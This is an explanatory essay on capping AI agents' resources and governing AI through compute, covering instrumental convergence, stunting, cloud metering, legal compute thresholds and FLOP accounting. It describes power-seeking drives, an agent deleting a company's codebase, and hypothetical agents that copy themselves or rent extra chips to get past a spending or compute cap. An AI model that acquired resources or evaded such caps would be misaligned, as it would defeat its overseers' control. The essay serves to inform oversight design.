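# What makes a resource meterable: quantifiability, detectability and excludability

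## Capping an agent's resources, and what a cap needs

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing its own actions, such as running code, sending messages or buying things. A resource cap is an upper limit on what the agent may hold or use. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safeguards for agents, developers increasingly give their agents a spending limit, a short list of permitted tools and a "sandbox", a sealed-off computing environment that contains mistakes. Larger-scale proposals would apply the same idea to companies and countries by limiting the computing power they use to build AI systems. In each case the overseer, meaning whoever sets and enforces the limit, restricts the agent's means without changing its goal. A cap works only for a resource that the overseer can count, watch and cut off, and resources differ a good deal in how easily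 this can be done.

### The resources in question

Most present-day agents run on a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these numbers through training, in which a computer feeds the model a vast quantity of text or other data, measures the error in each output, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Running new input through the finished model to produce an output is called inference. A training run takes a large amount of computation and then ends. Inference takes little computation per answer, but an agent needs more of it for every step, so the agent keeps using computation for as long as it works.

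Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplications and additions, which specialised chips carry out in parallel. One such chip, Nvidia's H100, can perform roughly 10^15 (a thousand trillion) operations per second. Developers install these chips by the thousand in data centres, which provide the power, cooling and cabling they need. "Compute" refers to both the chips and the operations they perform. Researchers count the operations in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single arithmetic step.

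Compute is one of seven resources that an overseer might try to cap:

- Compute runs the agent's model and trains its successors.
- Energy powers and cools the chips, along with any other machine the agent operates.
- Money buys most of the other items on this list.
- Data includes both the material from which a model learns and the information an agent looks up as it works.
- Network access is the set of connections through which an agent can reach other computers.
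- Actuators are the devices and interfaces through which an agent's output changes something outside it, from a robot arm to an account that trades shares.
- Influence is the ability to get people, or other agents, to do what the agent's goal requires.

Less tangible resources, such as access, matter as much as expensive ones. In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase, an incident that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites as a reason for sandboxing. Deleting files takes almost no compute or money, and the agent could do it because it had access to the codebase.

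### Why limit means instead of specifying goals

Designers do not know how to reliably write down a goal that would make an agent safe. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, point out that a very powerful agent could filter someone's spam by shutting down the internet, or cure a patient's cancer by killing the patient. A designer can add exceptions, but a more powerful agent needs a longer list of them. An overseer also cannot look up the goal an agent has ended up with. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, trace an agent's objectives to a mixture of training, instructions, user requests and accumulated memories that no human fully controls or observes.

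An agent's means are easier to generalise about than its goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", including one to acquire resources. He defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His standard example is a chess-playing robot, which needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) argues that this harmless-looking goal therefore gives the robot a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) generalises the point to say that more space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work) help with almost any goal.

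*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the argument its usual name, instrumental convergence. It holds that some intermediate aims help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even an agent with a modest goal may keep using more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check helps less than the one before, but the agent continues as long as using the resources has no relevant downside for it and no other action has a higher expected value.

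Bostrom attaches conditions to the thesis. Acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to get them or turn them into something useful, or whose rivals have already taken what was available. The strongest conclusions concern a superintelligence with mature technology and no competitors. For more ordinary agents, what matters is how useful the resources are. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives more familiar examples of resources that serve a very wide variety of objectives: money, material goods, compute, infrastructure, energy, skilled labour and social influence.

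This literature tends to conflate a prediction about behaviour (agents with almost any goal will seek more resources) with a claim about ability (agents with almost any goal can do little without them). The prediction is open to dispute. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to ask what an agent would choose if its desires were picked at random. Gallow found biases towards leaving less to chance and towards preserving those desires, but no reason to think the agent would more likely than not choose to acquire resources. Critics object that no action in Gallow's models resembles building up resources for later use. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) take the middle position that resources may acquire instrumental value depending on the system and its constraints, but that not every capable AI must seek power.

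A cap needs only the claim about ability, which is much harder to deny than the disputed prediction. Arbel and colleagues call this claim the "resource constraint thesis", and their plainest example is that an AI with no compute cannot run at all. This gives hope that a limit on resources will hold whatever the agent's goal turns out to be. The disputed prediction still matters because, if it is right, agents will push against their caps. Omohundro, discussing attempts to stop an AI from modifying its own code, warned that a capable system would treat any barrier as a problem to solve.

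Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) separates methods that shape an AI's motives from methods that limit its capabilities. Resource caps limit capabilities, and many of them are versions of what Bostrom calls stunting, which means running the AI on slow hardware, giving it less memory or restricting the data it can process. According to John Danaher's summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom thinks an overseer must stunt the AI enough that it can't overcome its handicap, but not so much that it becomes another piece of dumb software. Data limits are especially uncertain, because an AI given only facts about peptide chemistry might still infer a good deal about the rest of the world. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on the same chapter, adds that capability limits seem only to delay the problem, since a less careful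 developer may build an unconstrained system that overtakes the constrained one. The notes also say this may be too gloomy, because a constrained AI might be useful enough to help bring about a more stable situation.

Another approach leaves the agent's means alone and penalises its effects. Armstrong and Levinstein propose giving an agent the utility function

U = u − μR

where u scores success at the task, R measures the agent's impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. The baseline for R is the world in which the agent never came on. One way to estimate R is to choose millions or even billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and ask how far the agent's being on shifts the probabilities of their values. The approach aims directly at what the overseer cares about. It also places the safeguard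 inside the agent's own objective and relies on the agent's own estimate of R, so the designer is back to getting a goal right. A cap works from outside, and someone other than the agent reads the meter. What the overseer gives up is a direct hold on effects, since a cap limits inputs and its bearing on outcomes needs a separate argument.

### Unit, sensor and gate

A prepaid electricity meter caps a household's electricity use. The customer buys credit, and the meter deducts what the home consumes. The cap has a unit, the kilowatt-hour, in which a 2-kilowatt heater running for half an hour counts the same as a 1-kilowatt iron running for an hour. It also has a sensor, which measures the electricity entering the home, and a gate, which is a switch that cuts off the supply when the credit runs out.

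Without a unit, the sensor could still register that current was flowing and the switch could still open, but the utility could not state how much was too much. It could only turn the supply on or off. A unit requires a quantifiable resource, one whose amounts the overseer can count, compare and add up. For agents, the unit is often unclear. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) lists money, time, tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and the probability of an unrecoverable error as possible terms for an agent's budget, and notes that somebody would have to find a way to combine them.

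A resident can defeat the sensor by running a wire around the meter. The kilowatt-hour is still well defined and the switch still works, but the credit no longer falls, so the switch never opens. To catch this, the utility needs evidence beyond the meter's own reading, such as a comparison of the electricity entering a street with the total on the street's meters. Detectability, the property that corresponds to the sensor, therefore requires more than accurate measurement of what passes through the meter. A resource is detectable if holding or using it leaves signs that let the overseer find undeclared amounts.

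Older meters have no gate, so they count use correctly but cannot stop it. The quarterly bill may persuade a household to run the heater less next time, but it arrives after the energy has been used. Foster describes the same failure in software, where an agent monitoring a company's cloud computers notices an anomaly, responds by renting more machines and calling paid services, and exceeds its budget before anyone sees the cost. Killing the agent then does not recover the money. Foster therefore asks for "anticipatory" enforcement, which predicts what an action will use and intervenes before the budget runs out.

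A cap also needs excludability, which means the overseer can keep a particular user from the resource, or cut that user off from it, without unacceptable expense or harm to others. The science writer Brian Clegg, whose review *Superintelligence 13* quotes, suggested that people could if necessary stop a dangerous AI by shutting down the power station that supplies it. That would cut off the AI, but also everyone else the station supplies.

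A resource is meterable when it is quantifiable, detectable and excludable enough for a given overseer to enforce a cap on it. The same resource can therefore be meterable for one overseer but not for another. A company that hosts an agent on its own machines can log every token the agent uses, while a foreign inspector outside the building can log none. Advocates of compute governance claim that compute has all three properties and that its supply chain is concentrated in a few firms.

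### Stock caps and flow caps

A cap can limit a stock, which is the amount an agent holds at one moment, or a flow, which is the amount it uses over a period. An account balance is a stock and daily spending is a flow. Capping one does not cap the other. An agent with a balance limit of $100 can still spend $1,000 a day if somebody refills its account ten times a day. An agent that earns $300 a day and may spend at most $100 a day will save at least $73,000 in a year, which it could spend if the spending limit failed.

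For compute, the chips are a stock and the total operations they perform are an accumulated flow. Ten thousand H100s running for 100 days at 40 per cent of their peak rate perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Five thousand would reach the same total in 200 days, so a ceiling on the number of chips only delays a training run of a given size. A ceiling on the total operations per run forbids any run that exceeds it, provided that the overseer can tell where one run ends and the next begins.

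### One agent, one firm, one state

Caps on a single agent are mostly software, and the overseer is usually the developer or the platform that hosts the agent. Some developers would rest part of their safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, on such limits. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives example claims of this sort, such as that a system cannot send direct commands to industrial equipment or cannot connect to the internet. These are caps set at zero, which are simpler than limits that allow some use because they need a sensor and a gate but hardly any unit of measurement.

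A cap per agent is hard to apply because it is unclear what counts as one agent. Arbel and colleagues open with a fictional household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. If the original and each copy have a $10 allowance, the household has authorised $180. To handle legal liability, they propose a type of company that AI agents run and identifiable humans own. The company holds the agents' money and compute in its own name. This arrangement would also suit a cap, because an overseer could limit the company's account and let any number of copies draw on it without having to settle how many agents there are.

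Caps on firms and states have a different overseer, a regulator or treaty body that does not own the machines and may not have access to them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists what such a body might need: thresholds for training compute, criteria for deciding which data centres to monitor, chips with built-in enforcement of usage rules, and hardware that can run finished models but cannot train new ones efficiently. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) cites proposed treaty caps on training compute as a precedent for a more ambitious cap on the "agency level" of AI systems. It compares this legal maximum to emission standards and nuclear material thresholds. Agency in this sense is a trait of the system rather than a resource it uses, so regulators would first have to agree on how to measure it.

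A firm's national compute allowance does not limit each agent separately, since the firm may devote all of it to a single agent. Strict caps on every agent do not limit the firm's total either, because it can exceed any total by running more agents.

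## The case for compute as something that can be governed

The most developed argument that an overseer can control AI through one of its inputs concerns compute. It comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, who have governments and large companies in mind rather than individual agents. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Importance: the amount of compute behind an AI system is one of the most reliable indicators of its potential impact, so a government that influences the use of large amounts of compute influences what AI does.
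2. Feasibility: governments can monitor and restrict compute, because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because very few companies produce the chips.
3. Conclusion: where there is good reason to govern AI through its inputs, compute is the best input to choose.

The conclusion is conditional and is not a recommendation to impose a cap. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the longer work, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues stress that being able to govern AI through compute does not mean governments should always do so.

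### Why compute matters

Much of the evidence that compute is important to AI comes from spending. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues reported that the compute used to train notable AI models had been doubling about every six months and had grown by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. The amount of computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, a less than hundredfold increase over thirteen years. Developers made up the difference by spending far more on chips because the extra compute reliably produced better models.

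Research on "scaling laws" supports the same premise. Researchers train models with increasing amounts of compute and measure each model's error in predicting the next word of a text. This error tends to follow a power law, so every tenfold increase in compute reduces it by about the same proportion. The laws are less reliable for particular tasks, where ability sometimes improves suddenly.

Compute also matters after training, since a model with millions of users needs thousands of chips to serve them. The amount of compute used to run a model can therefore be a rough indicator of how widely it is used, although some uses matter far more than others.

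The case for governing compute also needs the importance premise, because a cap on a resource can be useless even if the resource is quantifiable, detectable and excludable. For example, an inspector could count, find and confiscate the steel racks that hold the chips in a data centre, but a cap on racks would achieve nothing because a developer could put the chips on shelves. To justify a cap on compute, an overseer needs evidence that a developer or agent with less compute can do less, and that nothing else easily makes up for the shortage.

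Sastry and colleagues give examples where this evidence is weak. AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, reached superhuman performance with fewer than 10^23 training operations, less than a hundredth of the estimated figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model of 2023. In another case, researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with a single chip and $200. A meter could have measured the compute accurately in both cases, but the amount would have been a poor guide to the danger.

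Better algorithms also reduce the compute that any given ability requires. The paper argues that the most capable models at any given time will probably still need the most compute. That would support a rule aimed at the leading developers, but not one meant to keep a particular ability permanently out of reach.

Most industries face rules on harmful products and uses, not on inputs. The paper argues for restricting compute, an input, because rules on use would not be enough for the most severe risks. Running one copy of a finished model takes so little compute that a regulator would struggle to find it, and a criminal group could run a stolen copy. Some harms also spread well beyond the computer that runs the model. For example, if a model designs a new pathogen, anyone who has the design can pass it on.

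### Why compute can be governed

The case that compute is detectable depends on the size of the largest AI clusters. A leading AI supercomputer in 2024 contained tens of thousands of chips and drew up to dozens of megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American households. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s announced by Amazon would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. The data centre that houses such a machine can cost billions of dollars and needs permits and a large power supply. By one estimate they cite, only about 140 data centres in the largest class, above 100 megawatts, existed in 2023. But owners can hide chips underground or inside other industrial buildings, and finding a data centre does not reveal which models run there.

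Computing power is excludable because chips are physical objects. Anyone who wants to run a computation must possess a chip or rent time on one, and whoever possesses the chip can disconnect other users. Computing power is also rivalrous, meaning that one user's use leaves less for others, whereas data and algorithms can be copied at almost no cost and the original stays intact. The US government, for example, tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

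Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up the speed, memory and communication bandwidth of each type. Talent has no comparable unit. Citation counts, for instance, depend on the field and favour older researchers. Closer government control of researchers would also conflict with their civil liberties.

The authors rate the inputs to training, and the trained model that comes out, as follows:

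| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are relative judgements, so compute could come first in every row and still not be meterable enough for a particular overseer. The table also covers only what goes into a model and what comes out, and doesn't compare compute with money, network access or influence.

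### What a concentrated supply chain adds

Unlike the other considerations, supply chain concentration is a fact about an industry rather than about compute itself. In 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It relied on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print very fine circuit patterns and which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI work. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports similar concentration in 2026, with only three producers of the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need.

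Sastry and colleagues argue that concentration strengthens the other three properties. It helps with detection because an overseer who knows how many chips the factories have made can subtract the ones with known owners. If thousands of small workshops made the chips, nobody would know the total. Koopmanschap and Barten do this subtraction with figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes another 1.12 million to China, and some of the rest belong to smaller known companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which puts a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

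Exclusion is easier too, since a government can stop a sale at one manufacturer instead of policing every buyer. The US did this in October 2022 with export controls that barred selling China the chips most relevant to AI. The chips are also easier to count, because a few designers account for most of them and publish their specifications.

The chip supply chain could become less concentrated. Sastry and colleagues warn that restricting China's access to chips gives it a stronger incentive to build a supply chain free of American involvement. Using the current concentration to restrict access may therefore help to end that concentration.

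Timing is also a problem. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the technology a treaty would most need, such as tamper-resistant meters built into chips, is also the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for the chips to spread, which is about as long as the present concentration may last. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic, partly because they expect secret factories for frontier chips to remain infeasible in the coming years. But a state outside an agreement could build its factories openly.

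Sastry and colleagues compare chips with uranium, another physical input that is hard to produce and that governments have tracked for decades. Chips have a more concentrated supply chain. Some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer, whereas each type of equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59. But chips are harder to detect at a border because they are not radioactive. Someone who downloads a published model also avoids the expensive training, whereas someone who obtains a bomb design still has to enrich the uranium.

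### Compute thresholds in laws and treaty proposals

Lawmakers have mostly used compute to decide which developers have extra duties, and have not capped it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and share safety test results. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

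California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. It requires the largest developers above that level to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents.

The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass this level in the coming months. The European Commission can change the figure but had not committed to doing so, and the amended text of July 2026 still has 10^25 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and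 impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Some treaty proposals would cap training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes prohibiting training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The cap is strict by current standards, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the paper's estimate.

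The proposal also forbids concentrating more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. (The H100-equivalent is a unit for adding up chips of different kinds, equal to the computing capacity of one H100.) The limit on chips backs up the limit on operations. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak rate would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days, but would need about five years to reach 10^24.

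Other proposals set different levels. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) outlines a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above a critical threshold, through control of the supply chain, licensing or the hardware itself. Koopmanschap and Barten compare its threshold with those in two other plans, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*:

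| Law or proposal | Extra duties, licensing or monitoring above | Prohibition above | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | None | Signed September 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 | Proposal |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | None | 10^25 | Proposal |
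| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 | 10^27 | Proposal |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 | 10^27 | Proposal |

A good unit lets negotiators state a limit exactly, but it doesn't determine what the limit should be. The limits in the proposed prohibitions differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, so they choose a low limit.

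The laws are also a weak test of whether compute is meterable. Ansari points out that the American and European thresholds both rely on self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. The thresholds show that cooperative companies can count their operations, but provide little evidence that a regulator could find or stop a training run that a company wanted to hide. The American export controls are a better test of exclusion, and Sastry and colleagues report that buyers have tried to get round them by smuggling chips and renting them in the cloud.

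### The objection from power and privacy

Even if governments can control compute, it may be dangerous to let them. People use computers in almost every part of their lives, so anyone monitoring computation could learn a lot about them. Companies would have to hand over commercial secrets that might then leak. A remote off switch in every AI chip would attract hackers and tempt authoritarian governments. Critics such as the policy analyst Adam Thierer and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard have warned that licensing would concentrate power, and large companies might shape the rules to keep out competitors.

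Sastry and colleagues raise most of these concerns themselves, and reply mainly that the rules should cover only industrial-scale computing. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so the rules would not apply to nearly all computing. Renting enough compute for 10^26 operations would have cost at least $100 million at the time, more than any consumer, university laboratory or start-up could afford. (Their assumed prices and efficiency actually imply about $500 million.) They also recommend privacy-preserving verification, regular reviews of the thresholds, judicial review, and reserving advance controls for harms too large to compensate for afterwards.

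This is a good answer to the privacy objection as long as the threshold stays high. On the same assumptions, a training run of 10^22 operations would cost about $50,000, and Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. Many universities and small companies could afford either, so this answer would not work for a treaty with limits that low.

The reply is less convincing about power. Limiting the rules to the largest clusters protects ordinary users, but a government or company seeking power would most want to control those clusters. Courts and public reporting may restrain an overseer in a country where they already work well, but they would offer little protection in an authoritarian state, which is the paper's own worst case.

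### From firms to a single agent

Much of this argument weakens when the cap applies to a single agent. The signs that make compute detectable come from very large clusters, but Sastry and colleagues estimate that one copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips. Two dozen H100s running for a year at 40 per cent of their peak rate perform about 3 × 10^23 operations. That is about a thirtieth of the EU threshold, and the threshold counts training, not the inference that keeps an agent running.

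The paper's case for regulating development even assumes that individual copies are hard to find. Its main privacy safeguard, exempting small-scale computing, would also exempt most single agents. A concentrated supply chain does not help much either, since an agent can use chips that their owner bought legally and declared.

A developer that runs the agent on its own cluster can meter the agent's compute much more easily than a regulator can. It can record every chip-hour (one chip in use for one hour) and end the agent's access at once. For the developer, compute is about as meterable as a resource can be, provided the agent cannot tamper with the records.

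The situation changes once the agent can rent chips elsewhere. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) finds that cloud companies could probably measure how much compute a customer uses and distinguish training from inference, without seeing the customer's code or data. They already collect much of the necessary information for billing. But these records belong to the cloud company, which may have no reason to share them with the agent's developer and may not know that its customer is an agent. Ansari adds that a customer can split its use among several providers, each of which sees only its own part of the total.

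Suppose a developer allows an agent 100 chip-hours a week on its own cluster, and the agent also has a payment card and an internet connection. The agent uses its full allowance and rents another 60 chip-hours from each of three cloud companies. All four meters are accurate, but each records only part of the 280 chip-hours the agent has used, and nobody who could enforce the cap has the total.

A law could require cloud companies to pool their records, which would give a regulator the total for every company in its jurisdiction. Heim and colleagues warn that AI work might then move to countries with weaker oversight, so they consider international adoption essential. A developer acting alone has no such records, so it would have to restrict the payment card or the internet connection to hold the agent to 100 chip-hours.

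## Quantifiability: having a unit that adds up

The total of 280 chip-hours in that example assumes that an hour on one company's chip does as much computing as an hour on another's. If the chips from two of the three cloud companies were twice as fast as the rest, the agent would have used the equivalent of 400 hours on the developer's own chips. Adding amounts is the hard part of quantifiability, since people can compare many things they cannot add.

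### Four kinds of scale

In the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether anyone could measure human sensations. One member held that a law relating a sensation to its cause meant nothing until somebody explained what it was to add two sensations together. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that the committee was really arguing about the word "measurement". He defined it as assigning numbers to things according to a rule, and showed that different rules give scales that carry different amounts of information:

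| Scale | What the numbers convey | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Whether two things are the same or different | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Also which is greater | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Also how large the difference is | Celsius temperature, calendar dates |
| Ratio | Also how many times greater | Length, weight, the number of eggs in a box |

Twenty metres is twice as long as ten metres in any unit, because zero length means no length. The zero of the Celsius scale is a convention, so 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50.

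A cap on a total requires addition, although many measurements in science do not. Stevens thought that theorists gave addition too much prominence, since people can measure many things that they cannot pile up or lay end to end.

### What addition requires

The German mathematician Otto Hölder worked out in 1901 when numbers can represent amounts that add. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky gave a standard modern version in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), under the name "extensive measurement". Rods laid end to end are the usual example, and the conditions are roughly these:

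- Any two amounts can be compared, and the comparisons are consistent: if A is at least as long as B, and B as C, then A is at least as long as C.
- The order and grouping in which someone combines amounts make no difference.
- Adding the same amount to both sides of a comparison does not change which side is greater.
- Two amounts together are always more than either alone.
- Enough copies of any amount, however small, will exceed any other amount.

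If a resource meets these conditions, there is a way to give each amount a number f such that

f(a and b together) = f(a) + f(b)

and the only choice left is the size of the unit.

A ratio scale does not guarantee that quantities add up. Density has a true zero, but pouring one litre of oil into another litre of the same oil does not change the density. Narens and Luce (1986) describe a class of structures in which quantities combine by a rule other than addition, even though the measurements have the same types of scale as those in physics.

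An overseer who can only rank holdings can still limit each one separately. American export controls do this when they set a performance threshold for a chip. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, describes Nvidia's H20 as a downgraded chip the company designed specifically to comply with such thresholds. A limit on each chip does not restrict how many H20s a buyer may own. To cap a buyer's or an agent's total across many chips, accounts or data centres, the overseer has to know whether ten small holdings come to more than one large one. Adding holdings together also removes the benefit of splitting one up, since the parts come to the same total.

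### Adding up chips

Chips of a single type meet the conditions easily, but there are many types, and newer ones do more. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, grew by about 65 per cent in a quarter to roughly 800,000 chips. The computing capacity of those shipments doubled in the same quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents. A cap on the number of chips would have missed part of the growth in capacity.

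Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The value of a chip in H100-equivalents depends on the number format used to measure its performance. Chips store numbers in formats of different lengths, and a shorter format is less precise but usually faster. The current rule uses 8-bit performance, but *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) used 16-bit. Suppose two chips are equally fast in 16-bit, but one doubles its speed in 8-bit and the other gets no faster. They count equally under the 2024 rule, but the first counts as two of the second under the current rule. A treaty that used H100-equivalents would therefore have to name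 the format, and might have to revise it. According to Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles*, 8-bit training could become standard by around 2028, and 4-bit training may follow.

The conversion also ignores a chip's memory and the speed of its links to other chips. Ten thousand H100s count as 10,000 H100-equivalents whether they are in one well-connected cluster, where they can train a large model together, or scattered across ten thousand offices, where they could hardly do so. The unit correctly adds up peak arithmetic, but an overseer who cares about large training runs would need a separate rule about connections.

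### Adding up operations

Training compute has a simple approximate formula for most language models. For each token of training text, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, which makes 4 more. With P parameters and D training tokens, the total is therefore

C ≈ 6 × P × D

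In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) applies the formula to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training therefore took 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below California's of 10^26.

The factor of 6 is an approximation. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training, gives a typical range of 5 to 8. For Llama, that range gives 3.0 to 4.9 × 10^25, so the model stays on the same side of each threshold. But a model with 100 billion parameters and the same training data would come out between 7.5 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25, so the choice of factor could decide whether the EU's extra duties apply.

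Even careful counts of operations depend on conventions. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* notes that some counting software treats a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while chip makers' specifications usually treat it as two, a difference that alone can halve or double a total. Researchers also treat smaller steps differently. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark that rewards training that uses less compute, leaves out the operations that update the parameters. *Adaptive Inverted-Index Routing for Granular Mixtures-of-Experts* (2026) counts a logarithm or a square root as one operation, and prioritizes consistency between methods over an exact record of what the hardware does. Counting software can also make mistakes. *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) had to recompute its figures because an automatic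 counter had omitted part of the work.

Counts of operations agree well once the counting rules are fixed. In *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), two independent tools differed by less than 3 per cent on the same model. The larger disagreements come from how an operation is defined, which negotiators could settle in a technical annex.

That definition must specify whether to count the operations that the algorithm requires or those that the hardware performs. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, explains that this repeated work counts as hardware operations but not as model operations. If a developer recalculates the entire first pass, the hardware performs about 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, so Llama's total would rise by a third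 with no change to the finished model. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, count hardware operations because those use electricity, although the energy per operation varies. A developer's declaration based on the formula and an inspector's power-meter reading would therefore refer to different quantities, even if both were accurate.

The number of operations in a chip-hour also depends on the number format. At its peak, Nvidia's older A100 chip performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 624 trillion 8-bit ones. A developer who switches to 8-bit can finish the same number of operations in half the time. A cap on operations would treat the 16-bit and 8-bit runs alike, but a cap on chip-hours would allow twice as many operations in 8-bit. An overseer could give each format its own weight, if the parties could agree on the weights.

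### How the European Commission counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) settle many of these questions for companies under the AI Act. They count all operations equally, whatever their format. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from an industry body, recommends the same.

Developers may choose their own method, and the guidelines describe two. One estimates operations from the design of the model, using 6 × P × D where it applies. The other starts from the hardware:

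C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is their peak speed and U is the share of that speed they achieved on average.

The two formulas can give quite different answers. In one of the guidelines' examples, a language model with 1 billion parameters used 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. The European Commission assumes that the chips ran at half their peak speed and calculates 6.5 × 10^23 operations. By the other formula, a model of that size would need about 108 trillion training tokens to reach this total, three times the largest number in any of the other examples. The chips probably ran well below half speed, or spent much of their time on work that the second formula leaves out. Chip-hours are easy to record, but converting them into operations depends on U, the fraction of peak speed the chips reached, which an outsider would have to take on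 trust.

The guidelines also determine which operations belong to a model. The general rule is to include all compute that contributes to its capabilities:

| Counts towards the total | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Compute that directly updates the parameters | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
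| Training any earlier models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one | Training a "parent" model from which the new model learns by imitation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score outputs |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| | Recalculating results to save memory |

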